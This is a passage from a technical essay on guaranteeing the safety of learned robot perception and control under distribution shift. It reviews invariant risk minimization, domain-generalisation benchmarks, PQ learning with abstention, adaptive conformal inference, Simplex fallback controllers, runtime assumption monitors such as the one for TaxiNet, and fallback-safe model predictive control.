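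Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examined when invariant risk minimization (IRM) works. In their model, each image contains some features with a fixed relation to the label and d features whose relation to it depends on the environment. They assume unlimited data from every training environment. If the image is a linear function of the features, and the network is restricted to linear features, IRM recovers the features with a fixed relation when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the features whose relation varies. If a hundred details of a home, such as its tiles, worktops and lamps, vary in this way, the engineers need at least 101 homes.

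The non-linear case, which is the relevant one for cameras, is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier can almost perfectly satisfy the practical version of IRM's objective and behave almost exactly like the right classifier on the training data. In environments that differ enough from the training ones, this classifier gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained one on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero where the misleading clues point the opposite way. The only protection is for the training environments to roughly cover the possible ones, which is a serious problem because IRM was meant to handle environments outside the training data.

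The practical form of IRM can fail even when the training data contain enough information to identify the invariant rules. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs such a case with two training environments, where the method fails because its test for invariance differs from the definition it is meant to implement. Causal discovery is also difficult to validate with the data at hand, as *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out, so the analyst may not know whether to trust the output.

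### What the benchmarks found

In the general problem, called domain generalisation, a network trains on several data sets, or domains, and then has to work on one it has never seen. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of specialised methods for this, and had reported that most of them beat ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested eight of these methods, including IRM, against ordinary training under identical conditions. The study used seven collections of images, held out each domain in turn, and tried 20 random settings for every method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

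Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised method and 66.0% for IRM. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four data sets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list a comparison. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They add that the same changes might also improve some specialised methods.

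One of the seven collections closely resembles the pan problem, more than the other six do, because it consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. IRM scored 51.8% on it and ordinary training 52.0%. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can find a better rule, but they could not identify the settings that would produce it from the training domains alone. A robot's engineers would have the same difficulty before deployment.

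These results are now old, and they don't rule out a better method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares newer methods on one of the same collections, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The best method reaches 87.3%, against 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% with ordinary training in 2020, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on the baseline.

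In the largest recent comparison using several kinds of sensor together, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on 95 cross-domain tasks. In one test, networks trained on video and sound from two kitchens had to recognise eight kinds of action in a third. In another, networks had to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound under operating conditions absent from training. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a network trained on data from the test domain.

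| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an unseen kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment in speech | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the overall gains marginal. That seems a little harsh for the motor, where the best method gained more than eight points, and for the kitchens, where it gained five. But each row of the table shows only the best of eight specialised methods, and the best method varies between rows. The method that did best in the kitchens came last on the motor, below ordinary training. An engineer has to choose a method before seeing the new conditions and can't count on choosing the best one.

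The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants a guarantee. A network trained on data from the operating condition it is tested under diagnoses the motor almost perfectly. When the hardest of the four conditions was left out of training, ordinary training got 42% right and the best specialised method 51%. The sensor data evidently contain enough information to diagnose the motor, but training under the other three conditions did not teach the network which patterns to use.

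Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. First, the available domains usually don't vary enough to identify the invariant features. Second, even if they do, those features may predict the answer only weakly where the system has to work.

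Kostin and colleagues also show when causal knowledge helps. Suppose engineers have a shortlist of feature sets that might be invariant, and have trained a predictor on each with plenty of old data. They then use a few labelled cases from the new place to choose between the predictors. For linear models, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortlist, divided by the gap in error between the best candidate and the others. Halving the gap doubles the number of labels, and Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Big changes in the environment tend to produce big gaps, so in the home with pans everywhere except the kitchen, a handful of labelled objects would probably be enough to reject the background rule. This is useful to a company that can run a short trial in each new home, but it doesn't guarantee the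 robot's performance on its first day there.

### Enough variety in the training data

Engineers can instead keep the training method and change the data. Suppose the pan robot trains on data from hundreds of places, including student flats, campsites and shops, and half the objects are pans. If the background is right only 70% of the time across these places, and shape is still right 80% of the time, ordinary training will produce a robot that follows shape whenever the two clues disagree. The robot learns the rule that carries over without any causal analysis, because relying on the background no longer reduces the training error.

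Engineers can create some of this variety artificially. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way to remove features. For example, a network that sees each object in many random colours can't rely on colour. If engineers happen to randomise the clues that will change after deployment, the robot should perform better once deployed. But they can deliberately randomise only the clues they have thought of, while a large and varied collection of real data may also vary clues that nobody noticed.

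Sinha and colleagues report that domain generalisation often improves most with larger models, larger and more diverse data sets, and built-in knowledge about which changes should not matter. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) offer an explanation for one prominent case, the image model CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A photograph and a sketch of a pan look very different, but people describe them in similar words. Learning to match images with texts therefore pushes the two towards the same internal representation, so a classifier trained on photographs has a good chance of working on sketches. Representations based on CLIP achieved the best results at the time on the benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

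Another no-free-lunch theorem in the same work shows that, without some knowledge of the target domains, no way of learning a representation can reliably beat a constant one, which discards the image. For every new domain where a learned representation helps, there are many conceivable domains where it hurts. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier specialised methods failed to beat ordinary training. Broad pretraining can supply knowledge of the target domains only if its data, from the internet or elsewhere, already includes something like the place where the robot will work.

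This makes success on standard benchmarks difficult to interpret. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the domains in these benchmarks are not well separated and may be too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because the pretraining data included similar images. People who favour broad training may not mind, since they aim to leave little that is new to the model. But if a model has already learned from millions of sketches, testing it on sketches does not show how it copes with new conditions.

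Robot foundation models extend the approach from recognition to action. They are large networks that learn from recordings of many tasks, objects and places, often with several types of robot. Many start from a vision-language model, so they can draw on web images and text as well as robot data, which are much scarcer. Engineers hope that a robot with such a model can pick up an unfamiliar pan in an unfamiliar room because its training included enough similar pans and enough different rooms. Sinha and colleagues caution that the gap between the data these models learn from, such as text, and what a robot's sensors measure, such as laser distance readings, is hard to bridge.

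The simulated tests from 2026 described earlier give this view some support. General policies lost only part of their success when Zhang and colleagues disturbed them. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, extra training on visual disturbances was associated with better results after the camera moved, but not after the arm's command frame rotated. Variety helped with the kind of change that the training data contained, but there is no reason to expect it to help with every other kind.

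In both benchmarks, researchers chose and simulated the disturbances, so the results do not show how often they will occur in real homes. A convincing test would use homes that supplied no training data, chosen by people outside the company after training had finished. The staff scoring the runs would not know which policy was controlling the robot. If the homes were a random sample of those where the robot will work, the success rate would support a guarantee about the average over such homes, by the exchangeability argument. But that guarantee would come from the sampling, and it would be just as valid for a narrowly trained robot with a lower success rate. Broad training can raise the rate, but it does not provide a bound for the next home, let alone for a kind of home the sample did not include.

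### Theorem or track record

The causal view provides a theorem whose assumption people can examine. For example, engineers have good physical reasons to expect a drone's thrust to depend on voltage and propeller speed in the same way in another city, and they know that wear can change this relation. But the theorem is least useful for networks that work from pixels, the components that most need it, because nobody can say which features they use or judge whether the relation between those features and the answer will last.

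Training on broad data has the better record on images, but its advocates cannot say in advance which changes it covers. They can reply that engineers have always relied on this kind of evidence. Nobody can prove that the next batch of steel will behave like the batches already tested, yet bridges built from such steel stand. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar comparison with Newton's theory of gravitation, which cannot be proved but has so far resisted falsification.

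This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a proof without assumptions. The analogy with steel is weaker than it looks, though, because engineers know a great deal about what affects steel. They test it at different temperatures and loads, check for corrosion, and know roughly when their test results stop applying. A large network's performance might depend even on the pattern on the floor tiles. If a robot has worked in a hundred homes, that is good evidence that it will work in the next similar home, but nobody can reliably say which homes are similar in the ways that affect the network.

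The case for causal methods would improve most if one chose its settings without any data from the new domain and still beat well-tuned ordinary training on many natural shifts, especially shifts that reverse a correlation seen in training. The case for broad training data would be much stronger if robots succeeded nearly as often in homes chosen by outsiders as in the training homes, and if the gap kept shrinking as developers added homes. The gap would also have to shrink for changes that nobody had deliberately put into the training data, because those are the changes that require a guarantee.

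## Assuming almost nothing and promising less

Learning theorists have also looked for guarantees that hold even if the new inputs are arbitrary or chosen by an adversary. The proofs about unseen inputs still apply to these guarantees, so the theorists promise less instead of assuming more. Some let the robot decline to answer (abstention). Others promise only that errors will average out over a long series of predictions.

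### Refusing to answer

Suppose a delivery robot has to judge whether it can carry a load without tipping over. In training, every load up to 6 kg was safe, every load of 8 kg or more was unsafe, and no loads in between were tested. Assume there is a fixed weight limit, so all loads below it are safe and all others are not. The limit could then be anywhere between 6 and 8 kg. If the robot answers "safe" up to 6 kg, "unsafe" from 8 kg, and gives no answer in between, it will never be wrong, whatever loads a new customer gives it.

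A robot that always refused would never be wrong either, so a useful promise must also limit refusals. A new load from the training distribution can fall in the gap only if it is the heaviest safe load so far or the lightest unsafe one. If 200 loads arrive in random order, the chance that the last is one of these is at most 2 in 200. After 199 training loads, the robot therefore refuses a new load from the same distribution with a probability of at most 1%. This limit doesn't apply to loads from elsewhere. For example, if a customer ships only 7 kg parcels, the robot will refuse all of them because 7 kg falls in the gap.

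Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a general theory called PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it will use the rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, these must satisfy

Prob_P(x is outside S) + Prob_Q(x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε

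The first term is the refusal rate on training-like inputs, and the second is the rate of wrong answers on new ones. P and Q may differ in any way. The refusal rate on new inputs can exceed the rate on training-like inputs by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If the robot refuses 1% of training-like loads and the distance is 0.3, it refuses at most 31% of the new ones.

The weight-limit robot did not need to see any of the new customer's loads in advance, but most problems are harder. Suppose the robot's suspension resonates in one narrow band of loads, so that it shakes dangerously only there, and none of its 10,000 training loads fell in that band. The band could be in any gap between neighbouring training loads. If the robot refuses every load that falls in a gap, it will refuse almost every new load. But if it answers "safe" for them, and the new customer's parcels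 all fall in the band, it will be wrong every time.

Unlabelled test inputs solve this problem. Before starting work, the robot weighs 1,000 of the new customer's parcels without learning which are safe to carry. It then refuses to answer in any gap that contains more than 10 of them and answers "safe" everywhere else. Because the band fits inside a single gap, the robot is wrong about at most 10 of the 1,000 parcels. At most 90 gaps can contain more than 10 parcels each, and even the 90 largest gaps together hold only about 5% of the training distribution, so the robot still answers for most familiar loads.

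Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a rule h that is right on every training example. It then searches the class of candidate rules for a rival that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, not counting those already refused. If it finds one, Rejectron refuses every input on which the two rules differ and searches again. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Once the search fails, h answers at most a share ε of the test inputs wrongly, because otherwise the true rule would have been a suitable rival.

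With a VC dimension of 10, a million labelled and a million unlabelled inputs, and 99% confidence, the published formula limits refusals on training-like inputs to 3.4% and errors on new inputs to 6.8%. Halving these figures takes about four times as much data, whereas ordinary learning without a shift needs only about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes this extra data is unavoidable. They also tested on handwriting a version that needs no training labels. Trained on lower-case letters and then given a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, it was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it refused were capitals.

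### Accepting or rejecting a whole site

A company may prefer a single decision about each new customer. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner examine a set of unlabelled test inputs and then accept or reject the whole set. If it accepts, its rule must have an error of at most ε on the new distribution. To prevent it from rejecting everything, it must accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

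One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of the inputs, of their squares and products, and of higher powers. If any moment of the test inputs differs too much from its training value, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs will also nearly agree on the test inputs. The method suits rules that polynomials can approximate closely, such as small decision trees, and training distributions with a simple known form, which camera images do not have.

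Small shifts can make these tests reject a site where the rule would have worked well. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that still accepts when the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is of the same order as the permitted error. It also gives faster algorithms for PQ learning, again only for certain simple classes and training distributions.

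If no rule in the class is perfect, acceptance guarantees less. Klivans and colleagues prove that the guaranteed error must then include a term proportional to λ, the combined training and test error of the best single rule. The robot can't measure λ. Stavropoulos points out that even when conditions haven't changed, the standard guarantee allows three times the error of the best rule. This is because λ is then twice that error, and the guarantee adds the best training error to it.

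### Stopping partway through a task

A robot usually has to refuse mid-task, after its earlier actions have affected its situation. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The robot learns to imitate an expert, such as a pilot taxiing an aircraft, from two sets of recordings. Those from the training environment contain the states the expert encountered and the actions they took. Those from the new environment contain only the states, like dashcam footage without the steering commands. The simplest version of the algorithm, SeqRejectron, assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and has four steps.

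1. From a class of candidate policies, keep those that match the expert's action in every state of the training recordings.
2. Choose any one of these as the robot's policy.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a few of the remaining policies as validators. For any policy that survived step 1, on nearly all of these recordings at least one validator should disagree with the robot's policy no later than that policy does.
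4. Run the robot's policy, and compare its action with each validator's action in every new state. Stop at the first disagreement, before acting.

The expert's policy is among the survivors, although nobody knows which survivor it is. On nearly all runs, some validator therefore disagrees with the robot's policy no later than the expert's policy would, and the robot stops before it does anything the expert would not have done.

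A few validators are enough. Suppose someone draws 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the robot's policy before any of the validators do is at most 1 in 20. The minimax theorem from game theory turns this into a way of drawing validators that works about equally well against every possible challenger, including the expert. SeqRejectron draws several such sets and combines them to make a bad draw unlikely.

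The guarantee has two parts, and with high probability both hold. Completeness means the robot stops early in at most a fraction ε of runs in the training environment. Soundness means that in the new environment, the robot's expected cost before it stops is at most ε higher than the expert's under the same stopping rule. If the total cost of a run is at most 1, the number of recordings needed of each type grows as log|Π|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This number does not grow with the length of a run, provided the class of policies does not either. Applying Rejectron separately to each step would be simpler, but the bound would be 10,000 times as large for runs of 100 steps.

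But the constants are large. With a million candidate policies, 99% confidence and 200,000 recordings of each type, the published formulas still allow early stops in 5% of training runs and an excess cost of about 17% of the maximum.

Goel, Pei and Wang tested a variant, designed for policies with random actions, on a simulated lunar lander. The training recordings had no wind, while the new environment had wind and a stronger initial push. With a suitable threshold, three validators and only 30 recordings of each type, the lander almost never handed over control in calm conditions but often did in the wind. The researchers chose validators by a simpler method than the theorem requires, so the result shows that the idea can work but does not test the guarantee.

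Recordings from the new environment are the most demanding requirement. For the runway aircraft, SeqRejectron would need recordings of pilots taxiing in the rain. The recordings would not need to include the steering commands, which saves work, but an engineer who collects them must already expect rain, and the guarantee would not extend to snow.

### What abstention still assumes

PQ learning allows any change in the inputs, but it requires the correct answer for each input to stay the same. If wear lowers the robot's real weight limit to 5 kg, the robot will still answer "safe" for a 5.5 kg load instead of refusing, because its training data leave no doubt that loads below 6 kg are safe. SeqRejectron allows the physics to change, but it assumes that the expert would still take the same action in the same state.

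The true rule must also belong to a class that the engineers have specified in advance. When the icy-path robot moved to a humid region, every temperature rule that fit the training data classified the new paths as safe, so the robot would never abstain and might be wrong every day. For the robot that moved from mild to freezing weather, the correct rule was in the class. That robot can avoid errors by abstaining, but it has to abstain on every cold path.

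If a class may not contain the true rule, engineers can make it larger, but the learner will refuse to answer more often. For almost any new image, a different version of a large neural network could fit all the training data and give the opposite answer. By the earlier formula, a learner using a class with a VC dimension of a million needs about 20 billion labelled examples to keep refusals on training-like inputs below 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if engineers instead accept a class whose best rule is wrong 1% of the time, nobody can in general guarantee a sum of errors and refusals below the square root of 1%, which is 10%, up to a constant factor.

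Refusals must also be harmless, or at least less harmful than errors. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where it would refuse some groups of people much more often than others, and recommend collecting more varied data instead. For robots, the more basic problem is that stopping can be physically dangerous. SeqRejectron's soundness condition counts costs only until the robot stops, so a lander that switches off its engine 50 metres above the ground still meets the condition. Goel, Pei and Wang also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and costs count until the end of the run. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires an expert on standby who can recover from wherever the robot stopped. Most of the next section is about making such stops safe.

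Some learners find out the correct answer after each decision. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting when an adversary can add inputs of its choice to a stream of ordinary ones. If the delivery robot had to answer for every load, the adversary could keep choosing loads inside the gap, where either answer would be wrong for some possible weight limit, and the gap would always have room for another such load. A robot that may refuse avoids all these errors, and every correct answer it receives narrows the gap. By the ranking argument, it refuses on average fewer than 20 of the first 10,000 ordinary loads, however many the adversary adds. However, someone has to establish after each refusal whether the load would have been safe.

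### Errors that average out

With feedback after every prediction, engineers can give a guarantee that needs neither a fixed labelling rule nor a known class. Conformal prediction turns a chosen error rate into a range around each estimate, but after a shift, ranges meant to miss 10% of the time might miss 40% of the time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the chosen rate after each prediction:

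αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, and αₜ is the rate used to set the range at time t. The error errₜ is 1 if the range missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range. Each hit raises αₜ by 0.1 points, which narrows the next range, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

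When the level is below 0, the range includes every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the range is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the level falls. Since no single update exceeds γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Adding up all the updates over T predictions gives

αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ − α₁ = γ × (T × α − number of misses)

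where the first term is the level after the last update. Dividing by γT shows that

average error − α = (first level − last level) / (γT)

Suppose the first level is 0.1 and there are 10,000 predictions, so that γT is 100. The last level is between −0.01 and 1.01, so the numerator is between −0.91 and 0.11. The average error is therefore at most 0.91 percentage points below the target and at most 0.11 points above it, which means at most 1,011 misses.

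This result holds for every possible sequence of data, including one that an adversary chooses, and does not require a good model, so it cannot guarantee much. A method that gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty range the other time would also miss exactly 10% of the time, without using any data. The ranges of Gibbs and Candès are useful only if the model is reasonably accurate and conditions do not change too abruptly, and the theorem does not guarantee either.

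They tested the method on daily fluctuations in share prices. They picked four of twelve companies because a fixed level clearly failed for them. The adaptive method kept coverage for these four close to 90% over two-year windows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They report that it did well on all twelve.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that too small a step size makes the ranges adapt slowly, while too large a step size makes them swing between very wide and very narrow. It also lists several later remedies. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory assumes a fixed prediction model and fixed reference scores, although the long-run bound does not. After a shift, engineers would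 usually want to update both the model and the scores.

Feedback is easier to get for forecasts than for perception. A robot that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check the prediction one second later. The runway aircraft can check its position estimate only if it has a more reliable way of measuring its position, and then it could steer by that measurement instead.

### Doing no worse than rival methods

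The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses a different long-run promise to defend induction against Hume, without trying to prove that the future will resemble the past. He combines the predictions of different methods, giving more weight to those that have done best so far. He calls this meta-induction because it applies induction to the methods themselves. Mathematicians have proved that, whatever the world is like, such a combination does almost as well in the long run as the best method available to it. Schurz concludes that using it is rational even if no one can know in advance which method will succeed. He argues that the combination currently favours ordinary induction because induction has so far beaten rivals such as fortune-telling.

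Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best single method in hindsight. Hedge, a standard algorithm, starts with equal weights and, after each prediction, reduces each method's weight according to its loss. If each loss is between 0 and 1, its regret after T predictions with N methods is at most √(2T ln N). Goel, Pei and Wang use this bound when they construct their validators. For ten methods and 10,000 predictions, the bound is about 215, or roughly 0.02 per prediction. The bound on average regret shrinks towards zero as T grows.

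This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the guarantee is only relative to the methods being combined. If all ten methods steer off the runway in rain, the combination will too.

It also requires more feedback than a robot usually gets. The learner can update the weights only with data on how each method would have done, including the methods it did not follow. Such data is easy to get for weather forecasts, because the weather does not depend on the forecast. A robot that turns left gets no data on what would have happened if it had turned right, and the right turn would also have led to different situations later. The usual definition of regret compares the methods only on the situations that occurred.

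### A good average with a crash in it

Suppose the runway aircraft could check each position estimate and steered to keep the whole predicted range on the runway. With the same step and target as before, the theorem of Gibbs and Candès allows the following sequence of 10,000 predictions. The first 800 are correct, so the level rises from 10% to 90% and the ranges become very narrow. Then it rains, and the next 100 ranges all miss. At ten predictions a second, the ranges are wrong for ten seconds without a break. Another 900 misses are scattered over the remaining 9,100 predictions, which brings the total to 1,000 and the average error to exactly 10%.

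Engineers could prevent the level from rising above 10%. The upper limit of 1,011 misses would still hold, and there could never be more than 12 misses in a row, because after the twelfth the range would include every possible position. However, the ranges would be wider in good weather. Twelve misses may still be enough to cause an accident, and an infinite range does not help an aircraft steer, so at that point it can only stop, if stopping is safe.

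A larger step would shorten the run further but produce infinite ranges more often. No step size can rule out the first miss, because the level changes only after an error. An investor can often recover from a bad week, so a two-year average is a reasonable measure of success. But if the aircraft leaves the runway on the fifth miss, it will not make the thousands of later predictions needed to bring the average back to 10%.

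## Assuming a safe fallback and monitoring the rest

Systems engineers often accept that a learned component will sometimes be wrong, perhaps badly. They base their guarantee on the assumptions that something will detect the failure in time and that the robot can then reach safety without the component. The impossibility argument about two identical lobbies does not rule this out, because it does not apply to a robot that may stop. The engineers have to show that such a safe action exists wherever the robot might need one.

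### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a hypothetical sorting problem, in which programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't prove anything about a faster one. They run the fast program first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The output is therefore correct however bad the fast program is, and Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

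A robot usually has no quick test for whether a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks whether a simple, verified controller could recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can handle. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

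The system has to switch to the simple controller before it reaches a safety limit. In lecture slides on Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares switching at the limit to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Engineers instead compute a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can return the system to normal without exceeding any limit. They use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. Under the simple controller this number keeps falling, so a system that starts below a certain level stays below it. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network.

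Foo also reproduces Sha's argument for putting effort into one simple core instead of several competing versions. In Sha's model, reliability is e^(−kC/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. Suppose a team's full effort gives one program a reliability of 90%. If the team splits that effort equally across three versions, each has a reliability of 0.9³, or about 73%, and a majority vote among them is right about 82% of the time, even if their errors are independent. Halving the complexity of the single program raises its reliability to about 95% for the same total effort.

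Sha lists three properties that engineers still have to verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must always run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault the engineers have considered. Timing is particularly difficult for robots. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that software that vets a robot's actions cannot halt the environment while it checks them. One method they describe calculates the safety of upcoming actions as the robot runs, but its computing time has no limit, so it suits only robots that can wait without causing harm.

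Könighofer and colleagues also survey shields, a type of safety filter. For a system with finitely many states, software can treat the environment as an opponent and work out which actions would let the environment force a violation. The shield then has to block only those actions. For continuous systems, no general algorithm can find the least restrictive shield, so practical shields also block some safe actions.

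Like the safety filters described earlier, Simplex and most shields need the robot's state to determine when to intervene. If the runway aircraft's position comes from its unreliable network, the switching logic may treat the aircraft as safely on the centreline when it is heading for the grass.

### Which assumptions to monitor

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind the safety proof. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) develops a proposal Seshia had made with Sadigh and Sastry. Software should analyse the robot and generate an assumption about the environment that is sufficient for safety but as weak as possible. "The road is empty" would be sufficient for a self-driving car, but it would constantly be false. The robot must be able to check the assumption while running and detect a violation early enough to respond.

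Seshia's assumptions refer only to the robot's own state, its sensor readings and its commands, so engineers don't have to list everything in the environment. The difficulty of making that list was the reason for the original claim that guarantees need restrictive assumptions. Engineers still need a model of which sensor readings are physically possible, but Seshia expects this to be easier because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

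Seshia's example is a car driving at 20 m/s past five slower cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. Its braking distance is 40 metres, and only the two nearest cars, A and B, are within that distance. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars at most 2 metres, so cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are at least 1 metre apart. Seshia allows two seconds for stopping. He concludes that the car is safe if A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. The car can check this with its laser scanner every few milliseconds. If the check fails, it can switch to a more cautious mode with a weaker guarantee.

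Two seconds is too short, however. The car covers 40 metres in that time at full speed, but it needs four seconds if it brakes evenly to a stop over that distance. In four seconds, B could close the gap at only 0.25 m/s. Seshia describes this kind of manual reasoning as tedious, and the mistake is a good reason to leave it to software.

The algorithm he presents, from earlier work with colleagues, treats driving as a game between the car and its environment. It maps every way the environment could force a failure, then looks for the set of moves with the lowest penalty for ruling them out, each at least T steps before the failure. The assumption is that the environment won't make those moves, and the monitor checks for any of them. In one example, car A has to keep car B in view while car C may get in the way. With T = 1, the algorithm rules out three combined moves by B and C from the starting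 position. If the monitor detects one, it alerts the driver to take over.

One step of warning might be too little for a real driver, but a larger T generally requires a stricter assumption. Seshia also acknowledges that the method divides the road into only a few squares, uses a highly simplified sensor model and does not scale well to large problems.

### A monitor for a taxiing network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues generated an assumption of this kind for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. They analysed the controller and the aircraft's motion without the camera or the network, and assumed that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily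 wrong.

Their simplest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right. That gives nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each with a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. The software first checks that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. It then finds all sequences of estimates that could take the aircraft off the taxiway or make it turn too sharply. The assumption allows every other sequence, so it is the weakest one that involves only the estimates.

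Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, but the network estimates that it is on the left. The controller turns right, which in the model takes the aircraft to the right-hand side, heading right. Only a left turn can now keep it safe. Three of the nine possible estimates produce a left turn. The next estimate must be one of these three to satisfy the assumption, but it can still be wrong about where the aircraft is or where it is heading.

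The resulting monitor has only seven states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. When Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into 101 strips, the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate on a laptop. This is a strong result for a network that nobody could have verified directly, and it holds in any weather.

It relies heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion, though, in which the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading the aircraft can reach, so the monitor in effect computes the true position from the commands alone. On a real taxiway, wind and tyre slip would gradually make that calculation wrong. A model that allowed for these effects would need a stricter assumption, and there might be no workable assumption based on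 the estimates alone.

The monitor may also intervene often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images. In one set of these estimates, when the aircraft is on the right, the network classifies it as being in the centre 40% of the time. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of violating the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for the more accurate version. After a violation, the model aborts the run, but a moving aircraft still has to brake without leaving the taxiway, and the monitor does not plan that manoeuvre.

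### Keeping a way out open

Sinha and colleagues address this problem with Fallback-Safe model predictive control (MPC), which they introduce with the example of the aircraft that left the runway in the rain. The controller relies on the camera network until an alarm goes off, and it always keeps the robot in situations from which it can reach safety without the network.

Engineers first choose how much error the controller will tolerate. For the aircraft, the limits are 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. Any larger error, however large, counts as a perception fault. The engineers then define a recovery set, the states in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely using only its basic sensors. The aircraft's recovery set is every state in which it is stopped on the runway. Its basic sensors are wheel encoders, which measure speed but not position.

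At every step, the controller computes two plans. One uses the camera to continue along the runway. The other, the fallback, reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without using the camera. The fallback must stay safe for every disturbance within the known bounds and every tolerated error in the current estimate. Both plans start with the same command, so the aircraft can still follow either one after carrying it out. If the alarm goes off at the next step, the controller ignores the new image and follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, it computes two new plans.

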